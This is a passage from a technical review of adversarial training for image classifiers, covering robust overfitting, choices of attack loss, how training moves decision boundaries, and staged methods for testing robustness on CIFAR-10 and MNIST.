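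The full method reached 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 44.3% without the proposed attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin loss, because the proposed attack also includes the curvature term. Li and Yu's only evidence for the margin loss alone is a set of plots of the loss around a randomly chosen image. The surface looks slightly flatter in these plots than after training with cross-entropy attacks. The difference was larger for single-step than for multi-step training, which supports their reasoning but is weak evidence that robustness improved.

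Guided attacks combine the margin with a term for the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, which gives the first step a more useful direction. Sriramanan and colleagues introduced them in 2020, along with guided adversarial training (GAT). In Li and Yu's comparison, GAT reached 39.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than the 41.5% for random-start FGSM training, which uses a plain cross-entropy step, and the 43.4% for seven-step PGD training.

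These figures need some caution because Li and Yu also list 37.9% for PGD training under Square, an attack that needs no gradients. Square is one of AutoAttack's four components, so the same network can't score 43.4% under the whole ensemble. They also claim to match ten-step training in 3% of the time, but much of that saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. SEAT took 1.5 minutes per epoch, 11% of the 13.2 minutes that ten-step TRADES took.

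### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through multi-step training and then falls, while the loss on the attacked training images keeps decreasing. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on four datasets, under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from the error rates they report. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

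| Dataset | Norm and ε | Highest robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, robust test error was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the fall and rise more gradual, and their lowest error was higher than with a sudden cut. TRADES showed the same pattern, with robust error rising from 44.1% to 50.6%.

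This differs from ordinary deep learning, where long training seldom harms test accuracy, even after a network fits its training images perfectly. The training attack still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but improvement on the training images no longer leads to improvement on new ones.

### Stopping early and averaging the weights

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy with PGD-40 on 1,024 images. Running this evaluation once per epoch takes about 41,000 forward and backward passes, or about 7% of the 550,000 needed for an epoch of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10.

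Rice and colleagues tried other remedies, including penalising large weights, masking parts of the images (cutout) and blending pairs of images and their labels (mixup). None of these three did better than early stopping, and combining weight penalties with early stopping added little. Adding unlabelled images did give better results at some epochs, although test performance fluctuated widely between epochs.

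Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. Standard PGD training, stopped at the right time, had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES by its inventors. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements. However, they chose the best checkpoint on the test set and tested with PGD. Gowal and colleagues chose checkpoints on separate held-out images, tested with stronger attacks, and found that TRADES was still 1.1 points ahead.

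Averaging the weights over the course of training also helps. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, it raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.73 points with additional images. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

### Does the cross-entropy attack cause it?

Robey and colleagues argue that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong surrogate loss for the attack, because BETA-AT shows little of it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, then tested the best and last checkpoints against FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-40, ten-step BETA and AutoPGD. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoPGD, followed by the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks.

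| Training method | AutoPGD, best | AutoPGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 44.36% | 42.62% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.34% | 41.33% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 45.00% | 42.90% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 41.44% | 41.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

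Under AutoPGD, the PGD-trained network lost 1.74 points between its best and last checkpoints, while the network trained with ten-step BETA-AT lost 0.20. BETA-AT's best checkpoint was no better than that of PGD training, so its only advantage is that its last checkpoint is almost as good as its best.

Some entries are odd. The last checkpoint from PGD training scored 42.62% under AutoPGD but 39.45% under PGD-40, which is normally the weaker attack. The best FGSM-trained checkpoint scored 94.26% under FGSM but only 81.96% on clean images. Catastrophic overfitting can't explain this, because the network still scored 42.64% under PGD-10. Taking the lowest score for each checkpoint reduces the dependence on any one attack and strengthens the case for BETA-AT, because PGD training then loses 4.19 points. But errors in the underlying measurements would affect both columns.

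In the comparison, BETA-AT also used about eight times as much computation per update as PGD-10. Robey and colleagues plot results for PGD and TRADES with up to 20 steps, but even five-step BETA-AT needs 46 passes, more than twice as many as PGD-20. Running PGD on cross-entropy from nine random starts would use about as much computation as BETA. Without that control, the steadier result could come from a more thorough search rather than the different objective. The evidence is also limited to one small architecture and one dataset.

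Rice and colleagues found more direct evidence against the causal claim. During robust overfitting, the cross-entropy on attacked test images rises along with the error rate while the loss on training images falls, which is a failure to generalise. If a mismatch between cross-entropy and error rate were the cause, we would expect the cross-entropy on test images to keep falling while errors increased. The mismatch also affects training and test images alike, so it doesn't explain why results on the two diverge.

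A two-class problem would be a cleaner test because the mismatch can't arise there. If the mismatch causes robust overfitting, the overfitting should disappear in that setting. No one appears to have independently replicated the BETA-AT result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* only reprints the original experiments.

### Other explanations

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, link robust overfitting to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise the truck logit on a picture of a car. When the label gives "car" a probability of one, the cross-entropy penalises this. Early in training, the network lowers its loss by learning both shared and class-specific features. Wei and colleagues argue that once the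 loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on the shared features, which makes it less robust on new images.

To measure this, they multiply each output of the network's last hidden layer by its weight in a class's logit, and average the resulting lists over attacked test images of that class. They then compute the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. For ten classes, the maximum sum is 90.

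| Checkpoint (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Shared-feature score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The score falls sharply as robust accuracy declines, and similar changes occur on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and in a vision transformer. However, the last checkpoint is more robust than the network at epoch 10 even though its score is much lower, so shared features alone don't determine robustness. The measurements also show only correlation, since Wei and colleagues did not directly change the use of shared features.

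Their theoretical argument uses three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight $w_1$, and shares one feature with each of the other classes, with weight $w_2$. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and both the attacker and the trainer use the margin loss. A short calculation gives the average worst-case loss, apart from a penalty on the weights:

$$-w_1(\mu-2\varepsilon)-w_2\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\varepsilon\right)$$

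Each shared feature separates the true class from only one of its two rivals, and the attacker can aim for the rival that is easier to reach. This lowers the value of the shared features by σ/√π. If ε is large enough, training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero while $w_1$ stays positive.

Wei and colleagues prove that a positive $w_2$ would still have raised the chance that the true class beats a given rival under attack. But the prediction is correct only if the true class beats both rivals. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the chance of beating a given rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%. At these values, the model is more accurate under attack without the shared features, so the theorem doesn't show why losing them would cause overfitting.

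The practical evidence for soft labels is better. A soft label gives some probability to classes other than the true one, often by copying a second network's predictions (knowledge distillation). Wei and colleagues cite an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%, and found little difference between the best and last checkpoints with distillation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes related work that attributes robust overfitting to hard labels and trains on soft labels derived from the network's own predictions. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists label smoothing among the remedies, together with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. Distillation can keep the cross-entropy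 attack, so its success is further evidence that the attack loss is not the sole cause of robust overfitting.

Another theory attributes robust overfitting partly to jumps in the gradient of the worst-case loss. As the weights change, the most damaging perturbation can switch abruptly, which makes the gradient for the weights jump. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between training and test performance. They found that these jumps add a term to the bound, and concluded that the term contributes to robust overfitting. *PRBench* (2025) uses their analysis and repeats this conclusion. But a looser bound permits a larger gap without proving that one will occur. The theory also doesn't explain BETA-AT's stability, because the perturbation with the best margin can switch just as abruptly.

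BETA-AT is also a problem for the shared-feature account. It still minimises cross-entropy with hard labels, so on that account a network trained with it should lose its shared features too. Measuring Wei and colleagues' score on such a network would show whether it does.

### Which loss to choose

For training with about ten attack steps, cross-entropy is the best default loss for the attack, together with early stopping and averaged weights. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, keeping the cross-entropy attack but switching to the TRADES weight update raised robust accuracy by about two points and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. The KL attack is a reasonable choice only with the TRADES update, and mainly when additional training images are available. These recommendations are based on results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and don't apply to networks whose logits are large enough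 to saturate the cross-entropy.

The margin loss is worth trying in single-step training, with a curvature penalty. The trainer should choose checkpoints using a multi-step attack on a different loss, because a test that also uses the margin loss could miss the gradient masking that Gowal and colleagues found.

BETA-AT makes sense when there are few classes, computation is plentiful and the trainer has no held-out images for choosing a checkpoint. Otherwise, early stopping avoids most of the same loss of robustness with about 7% more computation. Ten-step BETA-AT needs more than eight times as much computation as PGD-10.

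## How the attack used in training moves the decision boundary

An attacked image can end up short of the decision boundary, on it or far beyond it. The weight update then raises the true class's score at that point, which shifts the nearby boundary. The size of the shift, and sometimes its direction, depends on where the attack stopped.

### One training point on each side

A logistic classifier with one input x is trained on two points, a negative one at x = 0 and a positive one at x = 1. Its score is s = wx + c, and it predicts the positive class where s > 0, so the decision boundary is at b = −c/w. With w = 10 and c = −5, the boundary is at 0.5.

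An attack with radius ε moves the positive point left, to x′ = 1 − ε. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,q\,x',\qquad \Delta c=\eta\,q,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{s(x')}}$$

where q is the probability of the wrong class at the attacked point. The step raises the score at the old boundary by ηq(1 + x′b). The boundary therefore moves left, away from the positive point, by about this amount divided by w. The table shows one step with η = 1 on the positive point alone.

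| ε | Attacked point | Position | q | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Well short of the boundary | 0.018 | 0.497 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Just short | 0.269 | 0.466 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | On the boundary | 0.500 | 0.439 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Far beyond | 0.982 | 0.398 |

An attack that stops well short of the decision boundary has almost no effect, because the classifier is already confident at the attacked point. An attack that goes far beyond the boundary has nearly the greatest possible effect, but the update then raises the positive score deep inside the negative class's region.

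When a batch contains both points, they push the boundary in opposite directions. With ε = 0.4, the attack moves the negative point to 0.4, which pushes the boundary right, but the positive point pushes it left slightly harder. After one step on the sum of the two losses, the boundary is at 0.497, closer to the negative point than before. In this example, the boundary approaches 0.5 again as training continues.

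### When the ε-balls overlap

With ε = 0.4 and a positive w, the worst-case inputs are 0.4 for the negative point and 0.6 for the positive one. By symmetry the best boundary is at 0.5 for every w, and the average loss there is ln(1 + e^−0.1w). Training can keep lowering this loss by increasing w, which makes the classifier more confident without moving the boundary.

With ε = 0.6, the attack moves the negative point to 0.6 and the positive point to 0.4, so they pass each other. The average loss for a boundary at 0.5 becomes ln(1 + e^(0.1w)).

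| w | Average loss, ε = 0.4 | Average loss, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

Moving the boundary does not help. The products of score and label (+1 or −1) at the two attacked points add up to −0.2w for any c. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss is at least ln(1 + e^(0.1w)). A negative w is worse still because it reverses the predictions. The loss is therefore lowest at w = 0 and c = 0, where the classifier gives every input a probability of one half and has no decision boundary.

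A classifier with its boundary at 0.7 is better than a constant one. It labels both clean points correctly, and no attack within 0.6 can change its label for the negative point, so its clean accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is 50%. A constant classifier has 50% on both. But the cross-entropy at the 0.7 boundary is 0.749 for w = 1, compared with 0.693 for the constant classifier. Training on cross-entropy therefore removes this boundary, even though keeping it would not lower robust accuracy.

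Removing a boundary is sometimes the right decision. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies two-class problems with noisy labels, in which the more likely label changes inside a narrow region. A classifier can give the whole region one label and accept some errors. If it keeps the boundary instead, an attacker with reach r can change the prediction for a strip of inputs whose width is at least proportional to r. For a region of width h, the first option adds about $h^{\beta+1}$ to the error rate, where β measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the two options add equal error at a width of about 0.1, ignoring constants. The most robust classifier may therefore give a single label to regions several times wider than the attacker's reach, which lowers clean accuracy. This result concerns error rates,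 so it does not justify the outcome of cross-entropy training in the two-point example.

### What a fixed ε guarantees

For a linear classifier like this one, an update on the positive point alone always moved the boundary away from it. But in a deep network, lowering the loss at the attacked point can bring the boundary closer to the clean image. Suppose the margin loss (the largest wrong logit minus the true one) is δ − 0.5 at a distance δ from the image, so the input margin is 0.5. The table gives one possible update for each of three attack distances, all of which lower the loss at the attacked point.

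| Attack distance | Margin loss after the update | Loss at the attacked point | Distance at which the loss reaches its old value | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2δ − 0.9 | −0.2 → −0.3 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| 0.5 | δ − 0.6 | 0 → −0.1 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.5δ − 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 1.00 → 1.40 | 0.50 → 0.40 |

Ding and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let ρ be the highest margin loss in the ε-ball before an update, and suppose that the update lowers the highest loss in the ball. No point in the ball then reaches ρ any more, so the nearest point with a loss of ρ is further away than before. What this says about the input margin depends on the sign of ρ:

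- If ε is smaller than the input margin, ρ is at most zero. The loss reaches ρ no later than it reaches zero at the boundary, so the update has raised a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and the margin itself has grown.
- If ε is larger than the margin, the loss reaches ρ only at or beyond the boundary. The update has raised an upper bound, which does not stop the margin from shrinking.

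The margin can shrink even in the first case, as the first row of the table shows, but it can't fall below the new lower bound of 0.35.

The guarantee covers fewer images for cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues derive it from the soft logit margin, whose gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient. The guarantee applies only if ε is no larger than the distance at which the true class's probability falls to one half. In the earlier three-class linear example, that distance was less than half the input margin.

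### Measuring which way the boundary moves

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves away from a correctly classified image:

$$v=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x)\|_q}$$

Here m is the logit margin, x̂ is the boundary point closest to the image, and θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights. The numerator is the rate at which the logit margin at x̂ rises. Dividing by the steepness converts this into a distance, so the boundary moves further where the logit margin is flatter. For the ℓ∞ norm, the denominator is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In the two-point example, the combined step changed the score at 0.5 by 0.027 and the slope was 10, which gives the shift of 0.003 towards the negative point.

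Xu and colleagues computed this speed on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained ResNet-18 and a partly trained robust one. They ran one PGD-10 training update on each, with ε = 8/255, and looked at the correctly classified images in the batch whose input margins were below 8/255. The boundary was moving towards 28.8% of these images in the normally trained network and 29.4% in the robust one.

These measurements are made directly in the full input space, but they cover only one update on one batch for each network. The search for x̂ guarantees only a locally closest boundary point. A negative speed does not necessarily mean that training is failing, since the two-point example also has a negative speed and still reaches the best boundary.

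Ding and colleagues tracked margins throughout training, which gives better evidence of lasting harm. After every epoch, they estimated the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images with a 1,000-step attack. Under standard adversarial training with ε = 2.5, some margins stayed near zero throughout while others grew beyond 2.5. At the end, 37.8% were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for their own method. These shares can include misclassified images, whose margins they define as zero. An ε of 2.5 is about five times the usual ℓ2 budget of 128/255, and the problem should be smaller at ordinary settings.

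### Training on the margin itself

The method that Ding and colleagues propose, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, tries to place every attacked image exactly on the boundary. The perturbation that does this with the smallest norm is the shortest successful perturbation. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the input margin with respect to the weights is a multiple of the loss gradient at this point, so lowering the loss there increases the margin. Each update has four steps:

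1. Separate the images that the network currently classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.
2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with the ε stored for that image. Then search along the direction of the result, inwards if the attack succeeded and outwards if it failed, for the point where the true class has a probability of one half.
3. Store the length of this perturbation as the image's new ε. Leave the attacked image out of the update if the length exceeds a limit, $d_{\max}$.
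4. Minimise the cross-entropy on the misclassified images without perturbing them. For the others, give the clean image a weight of one third and the attacked image two thirds.

Training includes the clean images because, without them, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD had difficulty finding the decision boundary.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of four sizes, which are given in units of 1/255. The number after "PGD" is the training ε and the number after "MMA" is $d_{\max}$. In the "gradual" run, ε rose from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs.

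| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD, 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD, 24, gradual | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

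MMA training with a limit of 32/255 had nearly the same clean accuracy as PGD training at 8/255 and did much better against attacks of 16/255. It is also less sensitive to the choice of limit, because an image whose margin can't reach the limit does not prevent the network from learning the others. But TRADES did almost six points better than MMA against attacks of 8/255, the usual test size. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

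They attacked each image with 320 PGD perturbations, ten made on each of 32 networks. As a check, they ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images, and it found nothing that PGD had missed. The test is fairly thorough, but it relies almost entirely on PGD, and their own difficulty with flat losses is a reason to use other attacks too.

Xu and colleagues object that MMA training gives all margins below the limit equal importance. Their alternative, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), minimises a cost that depends on the input margin R:

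$$h(R)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}\ \text{ if } R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The slope of this cost is $-e^{-\alpha R}$, so increasing a small margin reduces the cost more than increasing a large one by the same amount. If α were 100, for example, the reduction would be about ten times as large for a margin of 2/255 as for one of 8/255. Training can therefore still reduce some margins, but it is less likely to reduce the small ones. Finding the closest boundary point for every image would take too long, so DyART uses a smoother lower bound on the margin. Xu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences over a range of attack sizes on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also say the best choice of cost function is an open problem.

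### Choosing the training ε

In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, raising the training ε from 8/255 to 16/255 hardly changed accuracy under attacks of 8/255. It raised accuracy under attacks of 16/255 by 10 points but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Training with a much larger ε than the test requires is therefore a poor choice.

At 24/255 the network performed at chance level, like the constant classifier in the two-point example. Overlapping balls probably weren't the cause, because photographs of different objects rarely match to within 48/255 in every colour value. The gradual run also reached 58% clean accuracy with the same final ε, so the network could represent a much better solution. The theorem suggests that training failed because nearly every margin is smaller than 24/255 early on, so the updates raise only an upper bound on the margin. Starting with a small ε gives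 the margins time to grow before ε gets large.

Gowal and colleagues tested much smaller increases, to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, which raised robust accuracy by about one point. The drop in clean accuracy is clear only in the runs with 500,000 additional images, where clean accuracy fell from 90.93% to 90.16% and then 89.39%, while repeated runs at 8/255 varied by only about 0.25 points. With the additional images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.36 points, so a larger ε is hardly worthwhile when there is plenty of data.

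Without the additional images, increasing ε improves robustness about as much as switching to TRADES. Standard adversarial training at ε = 9.6/255 was only 0.1 points less robust than TRADES at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues saw no similar gain from increasing ε in TRADES, possibly because TRADES already balances clean and robust accuracy.

A network's robustness can also end abruptly near its training ε. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with perturbations of different sizes, its accuracy held for sizes up to the training value of 0.3 and dropped sharply at slightly larger ones.

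### Adjusting the attack or the weight for each image

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the number of steps as

$$t=\min\left(t_{\text{first}}+\tau,\;T\right)$$

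where $t_{\text{first}}$ is the first step at which the label is wrong, τ is a small number of extra steps, such as two, and T is the usual maximum. An image that crosses the boundary on its first step then needs three steps instead of ten. As the network becomes more robust, PGD takes longer to cross the boundary, so the attack grows stronger without a schedule.

The aim is to avoid cross-over mixture, the 2020 paper's term for attacked images of one class landing among those of another. The two-point example shows why this could help. With ε = 0.6 and w = 10, the full attack moves each point 0.1 past the boundary, and one training step on both points reduces w by 0.146. If the attack stops 0.01 past the boundary, the step reduces w by only 0.0105. The boundary lasts much longer and both clean points keep the right label, but an attack of size 0.6 still succeeds on both.

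Stopping the attack early preserves the trainer's guarantee in principle, because the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 at any misclassified point, but the guarantee assumes that PGD finds an error whenever one exists. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses the method to represent adversarial training in its experiments because it combines high clean accuracy with robustness and works on both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

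Geometry-aware reweighting (GAIRAT), from 2021, keeps the full attack but gives more weight to images near the boundary. It measures closeness by the number of PGD steps needed to change the label. Xu and colleagues cite later work showing that this count is often a poor measure of how vulnerable an image is. In the earlier two-ReLU network, for example, PGD from the clean input climbs the wrong peak of the loss and never changes the label. GAIRAT would give that input little weight, although an adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation. Other researchers have replaced the step count with the logit margin, but the margin can also change without the boundary moving.

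GAIRAT's robust accuracy also fell under attacks stronger than the PGD attacks used in the tests that first supported it. The low weights may be part of the reason. An image with a low weight does little to train the network to separate that image's logits, and small logits can weaken attacks on cross-entropy, as in the hypersphere network.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2022 that adversarial training pushes the boundary unnecessarily far out along some attack directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Their method adds "helper" examples, made by doubling the length of each perturbation and labelling the result with the wrong class that a normally trained network predicts. The boundary then tends to settle between the attacked image and the helper. For a positive point at 1 and ε = 0.2, the attacked point is 0.8 and the helper is 0.6, which favours a boundary near 0.7. However, the helper's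 label is a guess. If the only negative example is at 0, an input at 0.6 is closer to the positive point, but the method trains the network to label it negative.

### Boundaries measured in trained networks

Many claims about how training reshapes the boundary, including the cross-over problem in friendly training, are illustrated with two-dimensional pictures. Friendly training itself can be tested by its accuracy. Projecting the input space onto a plane can put distant points in the same place, so distances in the picture are unreliable. A flat slice through the space preserves distances but shows only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

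In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) instead measured distances to the boundary in the full space. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly, they searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The table, calculated from the accuracies they report, gives the share of images whose boundary was further away than a given distance, for a normally trained ResNet-50 and one trained adversarially at ε = 0.5.

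| Distance | Normal, nearest direction | Normal, tenth direction | Adversarial, nearest direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The paper's results show that adversarial training moved the boundary outwards, although its abstract suggests that distances shrink. The movement was uneven. The boundary was still within the training radius of 0.5 for 28% of the images, but more than twice that far away for 40%. This fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that a fixed ε leaves some margins small and makes others larger than necessary. It is also consistent with the excess margins that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe, but it doesn't show whether those margins reduce clean accuracy. All the distances are upper estimates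 because the search may miss a closer boundary point.

The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span, and the boundary was usually close in those directions too. Adversarial examples near an image therefore fill a broad region, which is evidence against the early idea that they occupy small, isolated pockets.

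After adversarial training, more classes lay close to each image. Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the nearby wrong labels were spread over the classes. The entropy rose for eight of the ten classes, including deer, where it went from 1.41 to 1.98, and fell for birds and ships. In the three-class example, the gradient of the cross-entropy could cancel because there were several wrong classes in different directions. Adversarial training may therefore make this failure more common, although nobody appears to have tested the connection.

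### Does a robust boundary need a larger network?

Mądry and colleagues argued for larger networks on the grounds that robust boundaries are more complicated. They illustrate this with a conceptual drawing of points and squares, and a small example confirms that it can happen. Suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and another has a point at (2.5, 1.5). A straight line can separate the two classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6, the boundary must instead separate the squares (ε-balls) around the points. A straight line with both of the first class's squares on one side must also have the square around their midpoint, (2, 2), on that side. That square overlaps the one around (2.5, 1.5), so no straight line works. The three original squares don't overlap, so a bent boundary can still separate the classes.

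Experiments support the claim that larger networks help. As Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of an MNIST network, the loss it reached on attacked images kept falling. Gowal and colleagues found that depth helped more than width. A 46-layer network took about as long to train as a 28-layer network that was a third wider, but was 0.96 points more robust. With additional images, the difference was 0.66 points.

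The evidence for the proposed reason is weaker. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary around 50 images, using networks with smooth activation functions because curvature depends on second derivatives. Adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries, both close to the images and at points between two test images. The difference was smaller along random directions. These results are unexpected if the drawing is right, but they don't refute it, because a boundary can be flat at most of the measured points and still have a few sharp bends.

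The total size of the boundary would be a more direct measure of its complexity. Burfitt and colleagues estimate it from how often small attacks on randomly sampled inputs cross the boundary. In convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training, smaller boundaries were associated with higher accuracy. The relationship was less consistent in fully connected networks. They did not compare normal with adversarial training, but doing so on networks of several sizes would test whether robust networks need their extra capacity to form a more complicated boundary.

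## Testing whether the trained model is robust

Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound is especially loose when the test uses the training attack, because training has already lowered the loss at the points where that attack tends to stop. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, FGSM-trained networks still resist FGSM but fail almost completely against PGD-10.

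A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them, because different attacks often break different images. On one network that Croce and Hein tested, the two strongest attacks left 33.6% and 31.2% of images correctly classified, but only 29.4% survived all the attacks.

### A test in five stages

It helps to change one part of the attack at a time, because a drop in accuracy then points to a cause.

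1. Run the training attack for longer, with at least 100 steps, several restarts and more than one step size. A drop means that the original search stopped early or depended on its starting point.
2. Replace cross-entropy with a second loss, such as the logit margin or the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). A drop here suggests that very large or very small logits were weakening the attack.
3. Attack each wrong class separately, as BETA does. This finds errors that an untargeted attack misses because it follows the wrong rival class or because the directions towards several classes cancel.
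4. Run an attack that uses no gradients. If it breaks many images that survived the first three stages, the network's gradients are misleading.
5. Write an attack for this particular defence, bypassing any component that blocks or distorts gradients. This exposes defences that stop standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

In the first stage, the number of steps alone is a poor measure of the attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, often below the value that a better step-size schedule reaches.

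Their results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with feature scattering, a 2019 defence, show how the stages separate the causes.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation by the defence's inventors | 60.6% |
| AutoPGD on cross-entropy | 64.4% |
| AutoPGD on DLR, five restarts | 49.0% |
| AutoPGD on DLR, each wrong class separately | 37.3% |
| Square, without gradients | 59.1% |
| Four attacks combined (AutoAttack) | 36.6% |

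Changing the loss lowered the estimate of robust accuracy by 15 points, although some of that drop may come from the restarts. Targeting each class lowered it by another 12. The targeted attack found far more errors than the gradient-free one, so the gradients were useful, and the main problem with the original evaluation was its objective.

### Checks on the attack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness evaluations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises three of its recommendations: adapting the attack to the defence, using diverse attacks, and verifying that the attacks have converged. Three simple checks can reveal a failing attack even when the tester doesn't know the true robust accuracy.

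Robust accuracy should fall as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, and it should reach zero once the perturbation has no limit. On CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only a tenth of the test set, so true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD is 30% at this ε, PGD has missed a successful perturbation for at least a fifth of the images.

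White-box attacks, which use the network's weights and gradients, should find at least as many errors as black-box attacks, which see only its outputs. If they find fewer, the robustness they measure is too high. This happened with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 90.6% accuracy under the best gradient attack in Croce and Hein's test but 88.6% under Square, a black-box attack. The threshold filters in the network's first layer may explain the gap, because they give no gradient below the threshold. The network is still highly robust, so failing this check does not make a defence worthless.

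More steps should not make an attack weaker, but they can weaken plain PGD because it returns its last point. Returning the most damaging point found so far fixes this. If accuracy still falls noticeably when the tester doubles the number of steps, the attack has not converged.

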